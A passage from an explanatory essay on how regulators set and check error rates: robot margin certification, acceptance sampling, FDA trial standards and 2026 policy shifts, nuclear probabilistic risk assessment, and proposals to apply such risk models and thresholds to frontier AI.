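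In the paper's worked example, the test has to show that the prediction error exceeds a candidate margin on fewer than 10% of steps. The score rises by 5% after each step where the margin was sufficient and falls by 45% after each step where it was not. The test certifies the margin when the score reaches 20, which limits the chance of a false certificate to 5%. This takes 62 good steps in a row, compared with 29 for an ordinary test with a fixed number of steps. Raising the gain to 11% per good step would also bring the e-value test down to 29, but a single bad step would then reduce the score to zero permanently.

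The steps don't have to be independent, which matters because the robot's choices affect what it meets next. But a certificate shows only that the risk was below 10% at some unidentified earlier step, and the risk may have risen since. Trakas and colleagues therefore assume a known bound on how much the risk can rise as the robot's position, controls and surroundings change. The robot uses a certified margin only if the certified risk plus the largest possible rise is within an overall limit. Otherwise it goes back to the large margin.

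Since certificates go out of date, the robot starts new tests at regular intervals. Each new test gets a smaller share of δ, the permitted chance of a false certificate, with about half going to the first test and 13% to the second, so that the total stays within δ. The risk then stays within the overall limit at every step with probability at least 1 − δ.

A simulated robot crossed a maze in 200 runs per setting, with an overall limit of 30% per step. The certified controllers never exceeded the limit in the five settings, so by the rule of three they do so in at most about 1.5% of runs. Two existing methods exceeded it at least once in 99.5% and 65.5% of runs, though they aim only to keep the average over time near 30%. In one setting, the best version of the new method reduced the average margin by 48% and the journey time from 54.4 to 51.3 seconds.

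A limit of 30% per step is too loose to guarantee a safe journey. The paper also bounds the chance that the robot ever leaves the safe region, and with a δ of 20% this bound reaches 100% within five steps of the earliest possible certificate. The actual chance may be far lower, because exceeding the margin doesn't always take the robot out of the safe region. The assumption about changing conditions is harder to satisfy outside a simulation, because someone would have to establish how large the disturbances could be and how quickly they could change. The researchers knew both for their simulated robot.

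### Sampling from the lot itself

Acceptance sampling needs no such assumption about change, because the whole lot already exists when the inspector draws the sample. Dodge and Romig suggested numbering the pieces and drawing chips with matching numbers from a mixing bowl. The randomness then comes from the inspector, just as it comes from the tester's choice of bases in a primality test. A supplier who can't influence the draw therefore gains nothing by hiding the defective pieces in one corner of the lot.

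Their calculations also assume that the inspector never misses a defect. If the inspector misses one in five, a lot that is 5% defective looks like one that is 4% defective, and its chance of passing the 132-item plan rises from 9.9% to 22%. Dodge and Romig cautioned against relying on samples, even with perfect inspection, for features vital to how the product works when it is feasible to test every piece.

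For an AI system, the lot would be all the conversations and tasks it handles after release. None of these exist when the system is tested, so nobody can sample them. Developers test on past or invented inputs instead, and the operating characteristic curve describes only the collection those inputs came from. Users and their requests change after release, and a larger sample drawn beforehand would not correct for that.

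## Error rates in drug approval

Drug regulators can't sample future patients either. Drug companies test a new medicine on volunteers, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses the results to decide whether to approve it for everyone else. The FDA is unusually explicit about its false-pass rate, the chance that it approves a useless drug. A useless drug does harm because every drug has side effects and patients may take it instead of something better.

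### The 2.5% convention and the second trial

In a typical trial, researchers assign patients at random to the drug or a placebo. They take the difference between the two groups' average results and divide it by its standard error, the typical size of a difference due to chance. The trial usually counts as a success if the resulting score exceeds 1.96. If the drug does nothing, this happens in 2.5% of trials. This false-pass rate is "one-sided" because it includes only flukes in the drug's favour. Counting flukes in both directions gives the more familiar 5%.

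The false-fail rate depends on the number of patients. Companies usually enrol enough to give an effective drug an 80% or 90% chance of success, known as the trial's power. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, note that medicine took these conventions from other industries, particularly manufacturing. There is little reason for both industries to use the same rates, because patients can die if an effective cancer drug is rejected, while rejecting a good batch of bullets costs money.

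From the 1960s the FDA generally expected two successful trials. If the trials' errors are independent, a useless drug with a 2.5% chance of passing each trial has a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing both. But an effective drug with a 90% chance of passing each trial has an 81% chance of passing both, so the false-fail rate rises from 10% to 19%.

The 1 in 1,600 figure also assumes that the company ran only two trials. If it ran five trials of a useless drug and submitted the best two, the chance of two successes would be about 1 in 170, so the FDA considers all relevant trials, including the failures. Independence between trials is harder to ensure. If a drug has a noticeable side effect, patients can guess that they are taking it and may report feeling better, and an exact repeat would have the same flaw. The FDA therefore finds two trials of different designs more persuasive than two identical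 ones.

### What the FDA proposed in 2026

In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and his deputy Vinay Prasad announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that one trial plus "confirmatory evidence" would be the default for new products. The change may matter less than it seems, according to the consumer publication *Worst Pills, Best Pills*. Congress had already allowed single-trial approvals in 1997, and many recent drugs had only one main trial, according to BioPharma Dive. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026), which covers approvals from 2016 to 2024, found that one was the most common number of studies per approval from 2017 onward.

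Makary resigned in May (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). His acting successor, Kyle Diamantas, later retreated from policies that Makary had issued in journal articles, according to RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*. The FDA's June draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), is therefore a better guide to the agency's position than the February article. Under the draft, a single trial is one of several routes to approval. A company that relies on a single trial needs either strong confirmatory evidence, such as a successful trial of the same drug in a closely related disease, or a trial that is "highly persuasive". Such a trial has many patients, measures an outcome as important as survival, and gives consistent results across patient groups.

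Under the draft, the acceptable error rate also depends on what scientists knew before the trial. The FDA warns that a single trial at the 2.5% level may not be enough when a drug seemed unlikely to work. If only one in ten of the drugs tested works and each trial has 90% power, a fifth of the drugs that pass one trial are useless, compared with 0.7% of those that pass two. But the FDA may accept a false-pass rate above 2.5% for a grave disease with no good treatment.

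One large trial can have a lower error rate than two small ones. If it enrolls as many patients as the two together and the passing score is raised from 1.96 to 3.23, a useless drug still passes 1 time in 1,600, but an effective one fails only 9% of the time instead of 19%. The real advantage of a second trial is that it protects against a flaw in the first trial's design, which a larger sample can't do.

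The FDA had already proposed guidance on Bayesian trials in January. The usual test controls how often a useless drug would pass. A Bayesian analysis combines a trial's results with earlier evidence to estimate the probability that the drug works, which is closer to what a regulator needs to know. For example, the main trial of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections that the FDA approved in 2022, formally included data from a previous trial.

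Under the FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), such a trial typically succeeds if

Pr(d > a) > c

where d is the size of the drug's effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as beneficial, and c is the required probability. Companies may choose c so that the false-pass rate stays at 2.5%. They may also argue directly that a 1 − c chance of an ineffective drug is small enough for the disease in question. A third option is to choose the criterion that minimises the expected loss from both kinds of mistake. The FDA gives this option one paragraph and no figures.

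### The loss rule

The expected-loss calculation is short. Let B be the benefit lost by wrongly refusing a good drug, L the loss from wrongly approving a bad one, and q the probability, given all the evidence, that this drug is bad. Approving it has an expected loss of q · L, and refusing it has an expected loss of (1 − q) · B. Approval is better when

q · L < (1 − q) · B, which means q < B / (B + L)

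The same rule applies to any system that a regulator must accept or refuse. If wrongly approving an unsafe system is 99 times as bad as wrongly refusing a safe one, the regulator should approve when the probability that the system is unsafe is below 1%. This threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses, so the regulator doesn't need to know the size of either.

To turn this into a limit on the verifier's false-pass rate f, let u be the share of submitted systems that are unsafe and g the false-fail rate. A pass then justifies approval if

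f < (B / L) · (1 − g) · (1 − u) / u

If L is 99 times B and the verifier fails 5% of safe systems, it may pass up to 0.96% of unsafe systems when half of submissions are unsafe. When only a tenth are unsafe, it may pass up to 8.6% of them.

Working backwards from an approval standard gives the largest loss it can justify. If half of the drugs tested are useless and trials have 90% power, approving a drug that passes one trial at the 2.5% level is justified as long as L is less than 36 times B. If the drug passes two such trials, L can be up to about 1,300 times B.

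These limits don't depend on how easily a drug passes. A drug that barely passes is more likely to be useless than one that passes easily, so a regulator who can choose the passing score should set it where q for a borderline drug equals B/(B + L).

### Error rates for deadly and mild diseases

Montazerhodjat and Lo set the passing score this way and chose the size of the trial at the same time. They assumed that a drug has a 50% chance of being useless, and that a useful drug improves the average outcome by an eighth of a standard deviation. With N people who have the disease and n patients in each half of the trial, the expected loss is

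½ · (f · N · L + n · L) + ½ · (g · N · B + 0.00004 · n · N · B)

B and L are now losses per patient. The first bracket is for a useless drug, which harms everyone with the disease if it passes the trial and harms the n trial patients who take it even if it fails. The second is for an effective drug, which patients never get if it fails and get later if the trial is large. With 1,000 patients in each half of the trial, the delay reduces the drug's total benefit by 4%.

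For B they used the severity of the disease on a scale from 0 to 1. They added deaths to years lived with disability (weighted by how bad the disability is), and divided by the number of people who had the disease or died of it, using US data for 2010. For L they applied the same calculation to the adverse effects of medical treatment, which gave 0.07 for every drug. A selection of the 25 diseases they studied shows how much the best error rate varies:

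| Disease | Severity (B) | Patients in each half of the trial | Best false-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2,087 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

The conventional 2.5% significance level is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lenient for the other five. The published version of the analysis, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives optimal ranges of 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer.

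For pancreatic cancer, the loss rule's limit on q is 0.71/(0.71 + 0.07), or 91%. Under this rule, the FDA would approve a borderline drug that probably does nothing, because approving a useless drug would harm these patients far less than rejecting an effective one.

This result depends heavily on the assumed 50% chance that the drug works. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that a 60% chance would raise the best false-pass rate for pancreatic cancer to 51.2%. Their formulas also imply that a 10% chance would lower it to about 4%, close to the convention. Assuming that a useless drug is nine times as harmful would have the same effect. The trial would also be hard to run, because it would need about one in eleven Americans with the disease. The direction of the result seems sound, but the 27.9% figure is too sensitive to the assumptions to write into a regulation.

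### Objections to choosing rates by expected loss

People disagree about how large the losses are. Montazerhodjat and Lo observe that someone dying of pancreatic cancer may worry less about side effects than a company that could face lawsuits over them. Their figures include only effects on health, so an insurer paying for useless drugs would want a higher L. They propose that an advisory board of patients, perhaps with doctors, companies and others, should estimate the losses, while the FDA keeps the final decision. They reply that a fixed 2.5% rate also implies a weighing of losses, and that nobody has had to defend it. This is a convincing argument for stating the weights, but it doesn't help anyone choose them.

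A more lenient false-pass rate may also lead companies to test more useless drugs. A company that knows its drug is useless still profits on average from a trial if the false-pass rate times the value of approval exceeds the trial's cost. At a rate of 2.5%, approval must be worth more than 40 times the trial's cost, but only 3.6 times at 27.9%. If more useless drugs entered trials, the assumption that half of the drugs tested work would fail. At the rates calculated for pancreatic cancer, 22% of approved drugs are useless if half of those tested are, and 72% if nine in ten are.

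Montazerhodjat and Lo answer the worry about gaming by separating the board's advice from the FDA's decision. That may limit lobbying over the loss estimates, but it doesn't change what companies submit. A better answer is to update the prior, since the FDA sees every application and could notice if the quality of submissions fell. Its June draft already allows a stricter error rate where earlier evidence is weak.

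Even without gaming, a lenient error rate could weaken trust in approval. Doctors rely on approval to mean that a drug works. If half of the drugs tested are useless, about 3% of those that pass a single conventional trial are useless. A lenient rate that raised this to 22% for one disease might make doctors doubt approvals for others, and a calculation for one disease at a time leaves out this loss of trust. But the FDA notes that many patients with grave illnesses say they would accept less certainty in return for earlier access. If a drug's label gave the estimated probability that it works, these patients could make an informed choice, and this might also protect trust in other approvals.

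Trust also depends on how a regulator changes its standards. *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former senior FDA officials were concerned about how the agency developed and announced the policy.

### Approval with later confirmation

A regulator can also approve a drug provisionally and require more evidence afterwards. The FDA has done this since 1992 through accelerated approval, as BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* explains. The company may show an effect on a "surrogate", such as tumour size, that predicts a benefit to patients, and must then run a trial to confirm the benefit. The FDA still requires substantial evidence of an effect on the surrogate, but it is less certain that this effect will make patients healthier or help them live longer.

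In February 2011, the FDA approved Makena, a hormone injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth early. It based the approval on a trial of 463 women that had found fewer births before 37 weeks, which the agency accepted as a surrogate for healthier babies. In 2019, the confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women found that the drug neither reduced early births nor improved the babies' health. The FDA withdrew its approval in April 2023.

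The early approval had made the confirmatory trial harder to run. American women had little reason to risk getting a placebo when their doctors could prescribe the drug, and most of the participants were in Russia and Ukraine. The manufacturer argued that the result didn't apply to American patients because these women had been at lower risk than those in the first trial.

Provisional approval does not justify accepting a higher probability of error merely because the mistake is temporary, since a refusal is temporary too if the regulator can approve the drug once the second trial succeeds. If the second trial takes equally long either way and withdrawal is immediate, both losses shrink by the same proportion, so the limit on the probability of error stays at B/(B + L).

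Slow withdrawal lowers the limit on how likely an approval can be to be a mistake. Makena's confirmatory trial took eight years to produce results and withdrawal took four more, so a mistaken approval lasted twelve years, while a mistaken refusal would have lasted eight. If the two mistakes do equal harm per year, the limit falls from 50% to 40%. A deadline for the confirmatory trial and automatic withdrawal if it fails would raise the limit again.

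### Applying the rule to frontier AI

Montazerhodjat and Lo could estimate both losses for drugs from national health statistics, and the FDA can estimate how many drugs work from decades of applications. Nobody has comparable data for the most capable AI systems. Estimates of L vary enormously depending on whether they include a catastrophe, and there is no agreed record of how many submitted systems were unsafe.

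Suppose one expert thinks that wrongly releasing a system is 10 times as bad as wrongly withholding it, and that a tenth of submitted systems are unsafe. If the verifier fails 5% of safe systems, the loss rule allows it to pass up to 86% of unsafe ones. Another expert thinks that wrongly releasing a system is 10,000 times as bad, and that nine in ten systems are unsafe. The verifier may then pass at most about 1 in 95,000 unsafe systems. Better testing of the verifier can't settle this disagreement.

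Provisional approval is also less useful when a mistake is hard to reverse. The FDA can stop sales of a drug, but a developer who has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can't get them back. Staged release, as with driverless cars, limits early losses only if problems appear while few people are exposed and the developer can still withdraw the system.

The rule can still show what someone must believe to support a release. If a verifier has 1% false passes and 5% false fails, a person who thinks half of submitted systems are unsafe should accept its pass only if L is less than 95 times B. Someone who thinks a tenth are unsafe can accept it if L is less than 855 times B. A regulator could ask developers to state their estimate of the share of unsafe systems and their ratio of L to B, and judge whether both are plausible.

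## Probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear reactors

Nuclear regulators have far fewer failures to learn from than drug regulators. Only one accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, has melted much of the core of a large American power reactor, and an accident rate estimated from a single event is very uncertain. Engineers therefore estimate the rate by listing the sequences of events that could damage a core, estimating the probability of each step from more frequent events, such as a pump failing to start, and combining the results. This method is called probabilistic risk assessment, or PRA. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used it for decades but does not base decisions on it alone.

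### One accident sequence

A reactor's fuel goes on producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the radioactive material in it continues to decay. If nothing removes the heat, the fuel melts. An event tree starts with an initiating event, such as the loss of the pumps that normally supply cooling water, and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. Here is one path through the tree for an imaginary reactor, with invented numbers:

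| Step | Chance of this step | Frequency of the sequence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The main water pumps stop | Once in 10 years | Once in 10 years |
| The emergency pumps fail | 1 in a million | Once in 10 million years |
| Operators fail to cool the core another way | 1 in 100 | Once in a billion years |

The figure for the emergency pumps comes from a fault tree, in which analysts start from a failure and work back to its causes. Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps and either can supply enough water. A pump fails if its motor doesn't start (6 in 10,000 demands), its valve sticks (3 in 10,000) or the signal to start never arrives (1 in 10,000). Analysts join these causes with an "or" gate and add their probabilities, which gives 1 in 1,000 for each pump. The reactor loses its emergency water only if both pumps fail, so they join the pumps with an "and" gate and multiply. If the pumps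 fail independently, the result is 1 in a million.

A real assessment covers many initiating events, including fires, floods and earthquakes. Adding up the frequencies of all the sequences that end in core damage gives the core damage frequency, usually expressed per reactor per year.

Much of the method's appeal is that it estimates an untestable accident rate from component failure rates that can be tested. By the rule of three, showing from experience alone that core damage happens less than once in 100,000 reactor-years would take 300,000 reactor-years without core damage. The world's roughly 440 reactors would need almost 700 years to accumulate that many. Showing that a pump fails less than once in 1,000 demands takes 3,000 starts without a failure.

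### Failures with a shared cause

The calculation most easily goes wrong when it multiplies probabilities at the "and" gate. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the foam around electrical cables. The fire disabled all the emergency core cooling systems of one reactor, and operators had to keep the core covered with water by other means.

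The simplest model of common-cause failure assumes that a fraction β of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables both pumps. If each pump fails with probability p,

chance that both fail = β · p + ((1 − β) · p)²

If p is 1 in 1,000 and β is one tenth, the first term is 1 in 10,000 and the second is less than 1 in a million. The pumps therefore fail together about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often as independent pumps would.

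A third identical pump would hardly help, because the shared cause would disable it too. A third pump of a different design, driven by steam instead of electricity, would reduce the chance of losing all three to about 1 in a million, even if it failed once in 100 demands. But it must share no cause of failure with the others. (Copies of a computer program are an extreme case, since they all contain the same errors.)

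An event that disables both pumps, such as a loss of electrical power, may also make the backup cooling impossible. Suppose this happens in one in ten such events. The chance that backup cooling fails when operators need it then rises from 1% to about 11%. The whole sequence now happens about once in 900,000 years, compared with once in a billion years if every safeguard fails independently.

Even pumps that share no cause of failure can fail together more often than the product of their average failure rates, if nobody knows exactly how reliable they are. Suppose there is a 90% chance that this type of pump fails once in 10,000 demands, and a 10% chance that it is a bad design and fails 91 times in 10,000. The average is still 1 in 1,000, but the chance that both pumps fail is about 8 in a million, rather than the 1 in a million that multiplying the averages gives. NIST's round counts for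 primality tests allow for the same effect, since a random composite number that has passed once is more likely to pass again. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (Regulatory Guide 1.174, 2018) tells analysts to account for this correlation unless they can show that it makes no difference to the decision.

### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

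The *Reactor Safety Study*, which the NRC published in 1975, was the first probabilistic risk assessment of whole nuclear plants. A team led by the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen analysed two American reactors and estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. The executive summary compared reactors with other hazards. It gave a chance of about one in a million per year that an accident at any of 100 reactors would kill at least 1,000 people, similar to the chance that a meteorite would.

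A review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reported to the NRC in 1978. It endorsed event trees and fault trees as a method, but concluded that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. The group could not tell whether the team's estimates were too high or too low.

The treatment of common-cause failure was one weakness. When Rasmussen's team didn't know how strongly failures depended on each other, it sometimes took the geometric mean of the two extremes. For two pumps that each fail once in 1,000 demands, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million if they are independent and 1 in 1,000 if they always fail together. The geometric mean is about 3 in 100,000. Lewis's group criticised this choice as arbitrary. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not regard the overall risk estimate as reliable.

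Two months later, the main water pumps stopped at the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The emergency pumps started, but workers had left valves closed on both supply lines, so no water got through for eight minutes. This common-cause failure did little harm by itself. The serious problem was a relief valve that opened as designed but then stuck open. The operators didn't realise that the reactor was losing water, and they cut back the emergency cooling because an instrument seemed to show too much water. About half the core melted, although the containment building kept in most of the radioactive material.

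The Three Mile Island accident improved the reputation of risk assessment. Safety reviews had concentrated on a sudden break in the largest pipe, but Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk. Lewis's group had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this finding. The study's ranking of the dangers was useful even though its estimate of the total risk was unreliable.

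### Limits on core damage and release

In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals under which a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the other risks that people nearby face. Accidents of all kinds killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, so the goal for sudden deaths from a reactor accident is at most 5 in 10 million a year. Cancer killed about 2 in 1,000 a year, so the goal for cancer deaths is at most 2 in a million a year.

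The NRC usually doesn't estimate deaths directly, because that requires modelling the weather, the evacuation and the radiation doses. Instead, it uses core damage frequency for the cancer goal and large early release frequency for the sudden-death goal. Large early release frequency is how often a lot of radioactive material would escape before people nearby were protected. If such releases happen less than once in 100,000 years, the plant meets the sudden-death goal as long as each release kills fewer than 1 in 20 of the people living nearby.

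Regulatory Guide 1.174, which first appeared in 1998, sets limits for plant owners who want to change the terms of their licence, for example by testing a pump less often:

| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Considers it without requiring a calculation of the total |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
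| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

The limits for large early releases are ten times lower in each case.

The NRC compares these limits with the mean of the analysts' probability distribution, which can be far above the most likely value. If analysts are 90% sure that a reactor's core damage frequency is 1 in 100,000 but think there is a 10% chance that it is 1 in 1,000, the mean is about 1.1 in 10,000, just over the limit. Expected-loss calculations also use the mean, because the expected number of accidents is proportional to it.

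Ten changes that each add slightly less than 1 in a million could together add almost 1 in 100,000, so the NRC tracks their cumulative effect. It also says that owners who combine several changes in one request should not offset an increase in risk from fairly likely events, such as a burst tube in a steam generator, with a decrease in risk from unlikely ones, such as earthquakes. This is sensible because estimates for very rare events are usually the least certain.

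### Risk-informed and risk-based decisions

The NRC calls its approach risk-informed rather than risk-based, because it treats the calculated risk as one consideration among several instead of the only one. An owner who wants to change a plant must keep any increase in risk small, comply with existing regulations or request an exemption, maintain safety margins, preserve "defence in depth", and monitor the effects of the change.

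Defence in depth means successive layers of protection. The plant should withstand hazards such as earthquakes, and its safety systems should prevent core damage if something goes wrong. If the core is damaged, a containment building should hold in the radioactive material. If containment fails, a site with few people nearby and a plan for shelter or evacuation should limit the harm.

Suppose an owner calculates that a new cooling system reduces core damage to once in 10 million years. Even without a containment building, large releases would then be a hundred times rarer than the limit of once in 100,000 years. A risk-based regulator might let the owner leave the building out, but a risk-informed regulator would refuse, because the calculation includes only the accidents that somebody thought of, and the building may also help with accidents that nobody thought of.

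The NRC distinguishes completeness uncertainty, which concerns risks left out of the analysis, from two kinds that are easier to handle. Analysts who are unsure of a pump's failure rate can describe their uncertainty with a probability distribution. If they are unsure how to model human error, they can try several models and see whether the answer changes. But it is difficult or impossible to determine the size of a risk they left out. For example, they have no accepted way to include the effect of how well a company manages its plant.

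The NRC acknowledges that it could, in theory, guarantee a minimum level of protection and drop any further requirement whose benefits don't justify its cost. It chose a stricter policy because of the uncertainties and because new safety problems keep emerging even in a mature industry. Owners may therefore have to pay for safeguards with almost no calculated benefit. That expense seems reasonable when nobody can test the total calculated risk, but the NRC's reasons don't establish how many extra safeguards are enough.

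The numerical limits are deliberately approximate when NRC staff review a request, so an owner can argue that a change slightly over the limit is still acceptable. Where owners may approve their own changes, the limits are firm, and an owner whose change would exceed them must ask the NRC. This distinction is useful for any risk threshold, because it is safer for someone other than the applicant to decide how flexible the limit should be.

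### Predicted and observed core damage

American power reactors have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years with one major core-damage accident. That is four times the rate Rasmussen's team predicted, but it doesn't refute the prediction. If the predicted rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year were correct, the chance of at least one accident in 5,000 reactor-years would still be 22%. At 95% confidence, the record is compatible with any rate from about 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 900 per reactor-year.

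The record is better evidence against very low estimates. If core damage happened once in a million reactor-years, the chance of even one accident by now would be about 0.5%. At the NRC's figure of 1 in 10,000, the roughly 95 reactors operating in the US would together have about one accident per century.

Power reactors worldwide have run for about 20,000 reactor-years and had three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. That is one accident per 6,700 reactor-years. Counting damaged reactors instead gives one per 4,000, because three cores melted at Fukushima, and including partial meltdowns at early and experimental reactors would raise the rate further. If Rasmussen's rate were correct, the probability of three or more accidents over this period would be about 8%. The comparison is rough, since his team studied only two American reactors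 and Chernobyl had a very different Soviet design.

At Fukushima, an earthquake cut off outside electricity, and then a tsunami flooded emergency generators and electrical equipment at several reactors. Adding up separate estimates for each reactor gives the right average number of damaged cores if the estimates include such a wave. But the total doesn't show that one wave can destroy three cores at once, which makes the accident much harder to control.

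### American rules in 2026

The legal standard for American reactors is "reasonable assurance of adequate protection". The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) explains that applicants have traditionally met this standard partly by following fixed technical requirements. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission developed these requirements mainly for large reactors cooled by ordinary water.

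Since 29 April 2026, developers have been able to use Part 53, an optional set of NRC rules designed for any type of reactor. Its standards draw on probabilistic risk assessment, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) notes that the older, more prescriptive routes remain available.

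The NRC has also proposed a larger role for risk calculations at existing plants, as part of what *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes as possibly its most consequential licensing overhaul in a generation. Under the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, an owner could use the calculated change in the risk of core damage and large early release to help show that a modification doesn't need prior approval. The owner would have to use a risk model that the NRC had accepted in an earlier application, and still maintain safety margins and defence in depth. The NRC states that the calculation would supplement the fixed requirements without replacing them.

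The same proposal would use the frequency of initiating events to decide which accidents need the most cautious analysis in a new reactor's design. Applicants could analyse rarer events less conservatively, and might be able to leave out some that are not credible. The NRC preferred initiating events to complete accident sequences because estimating the sequences would usually require a full risk assessment. However, a rare initiating event can add as much risk as a common one. An event that happens once in 100,000 years and always damages the core adds as much to core damage frequency as one that happens every ten years and damages the core once in every 10,000 occurrences.

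A further proposal would match earthquake requirements more closely to risk (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). Both proposals implement a presidential order of May 2025, and neither was final by late October 2026. The first major reactor rule the NRC finalised under the order was much narrower. It lets applicants reuse test data from government reactor projects (gHale, 2026, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*).

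### Applying the method to AI

Several groups have tried to adapt these methods to AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that engineers can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers, and combine their failure rates. Nobody can divide a modern neural network this way. An AI system may also fail in new ways during operation that a fault tree drawn up beforehand would not include.

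Their procedure therefore starts from what the system can do, what it knows and what it can access. Assessors use these to search for hazards, then trace how each could lead to harm in society. They estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because there is too little data for precise probabilities. They also record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate.

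Broad ranges reflect uncertainty better than precise guesses, but they become very wide when analysts multiply them. Suppose each of a scenario's four steps has a probability between 1% and 10%. The probability of the whole scenario is then between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000. If the errors in the four estimates are independent, they partly cancel, and the plausible range narrows to a factor of about 170. But the errors don't cancel if the same experts are too optimistic about every step.

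Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that a risk model needs both scenarios and estimates. AI companies mostly publish measurements of what their models can do, but these are only an input to a risk model. The risk also depends on who would misuse the system, what they would attack and how each step would lead to harm. They suggest that developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with risk thresholds set in advance.

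Touzet and colleagues also compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probabilistic estimates with fixed requirements. This combination is harder to achieve for AI. When a reactor's risk estimate is doubtful, the regulator can still require a containment building, whose strength engineers can calculate. Few AI safeguards offer a comparable guarantee, so Touzet and colleagues call for research on AI systems with properties that developers can prove.

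*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), from the University of California, Berkeley, proposes a different way to combine the probabilities, using Bayesian networks to estimate the risk. It recommends quantitative thresholds and criticises company thresholds that rely only on capability tests or narrow scenarios. For example, OpenAI's "High" level for cyberattacks covers a model that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up such attacks, but it doesn't specify how many more attacks would follow or how much damage they would do.

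A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows from causes to effects and a table of probabilities for each effect given its causes. The Berkeley case study is about phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to steal passwords or money. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a network represents dependence. Suppose a company's spam filter misses one fraudulent message in ten, and its staff would fall for one in ten. If these errors were independent, one message in a hundred would get past both.

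But both safeguards do worse on well-written messages. Suppose a tenth of the messages are well written, and each safeguard fails on 55% of those and 5% of the rest. Each still fails on 10% overall, but about 3% of messages now get past both. If criminals use AI to make half of their messages well written, that figure rises to 15%. Analysts can also update the network as evidence arrives. For example, once the filter has missed a message, the chance that the message is well written rises from 10% to 55%.

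Members of these groups later worked together on *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts. The paper compares Bayesian networks with scenario-based estimates and lists unresolved questions, including how to combine different kinds of evidence and how to check whether a risk model is right.

### Auditing expert guesses

Most of the numbers in a risk model for AI would be expert guesses. A reactor analyst can look up how often a type of pump has failed to start, but nobody has comparable records of AI systems helping people carry out catastrophic attacks. Multiplying guesses together can produce a figure that looks like a measurement, and a developer who wants approval could choose favourable guesses.

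The main reply is that people who approve AI systems without a risk model are guessing too, and that explicit guesses can at least be audited. Wisakanto and colleagues observe that current AI assessments often leave critical assumptions undocumented, so nobody can verify how far their safety claims extend. The history of reactor safety partly supports this reply. Lewis's group could challenge the geometric mean because Rasmussen's team had published its methods. But the audit could establish only that the stated uncertainty was too small, not what the true risk was.

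An audited model of AI risk is therefore more useful for deciding what to test next than for justifying approval on the grounds that a system's estimated risk is 1 in a million rather than 1 in 10,000. If a system meets a threshold only on the assumption that two safeguards fail independently, the regulator should ask for evidence of independence. Agreement among experts is weak evidence here, because experts who have read the same papers may all make the same mistake.

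Records of near misses would be better evidence. The NRC has analysed near misses at reactors systematically since 1979, following a recommendation from Lewis's group. Such records can reveal dependence between safeguards long before an accident does. Suppose 95 reactors each tested two emergency pumps every month. If the joint failure rate were 1 in 10,000, both pumps would fail the same test about once in nine years. If it were 1 in a million, this would happen about once in 900 years. AI developers could record every case in which one safeguard failed, and whether the next one worked. After enough cases, they could replace a guess about independence with a measured rate.

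## Software for reactor protection and flight control

Emergency pumps fail often enough for engineers to count the failures. Software fails because of mistakes in its design, not wear. A program with a mistake fails whenever it receives inputs that trigger the mistake, so its failure rate is the rate at which those inputs occur in use. For programs that fly airliners or shut down reactors, regulators often want a rate so low that no feasible test could confirm it.

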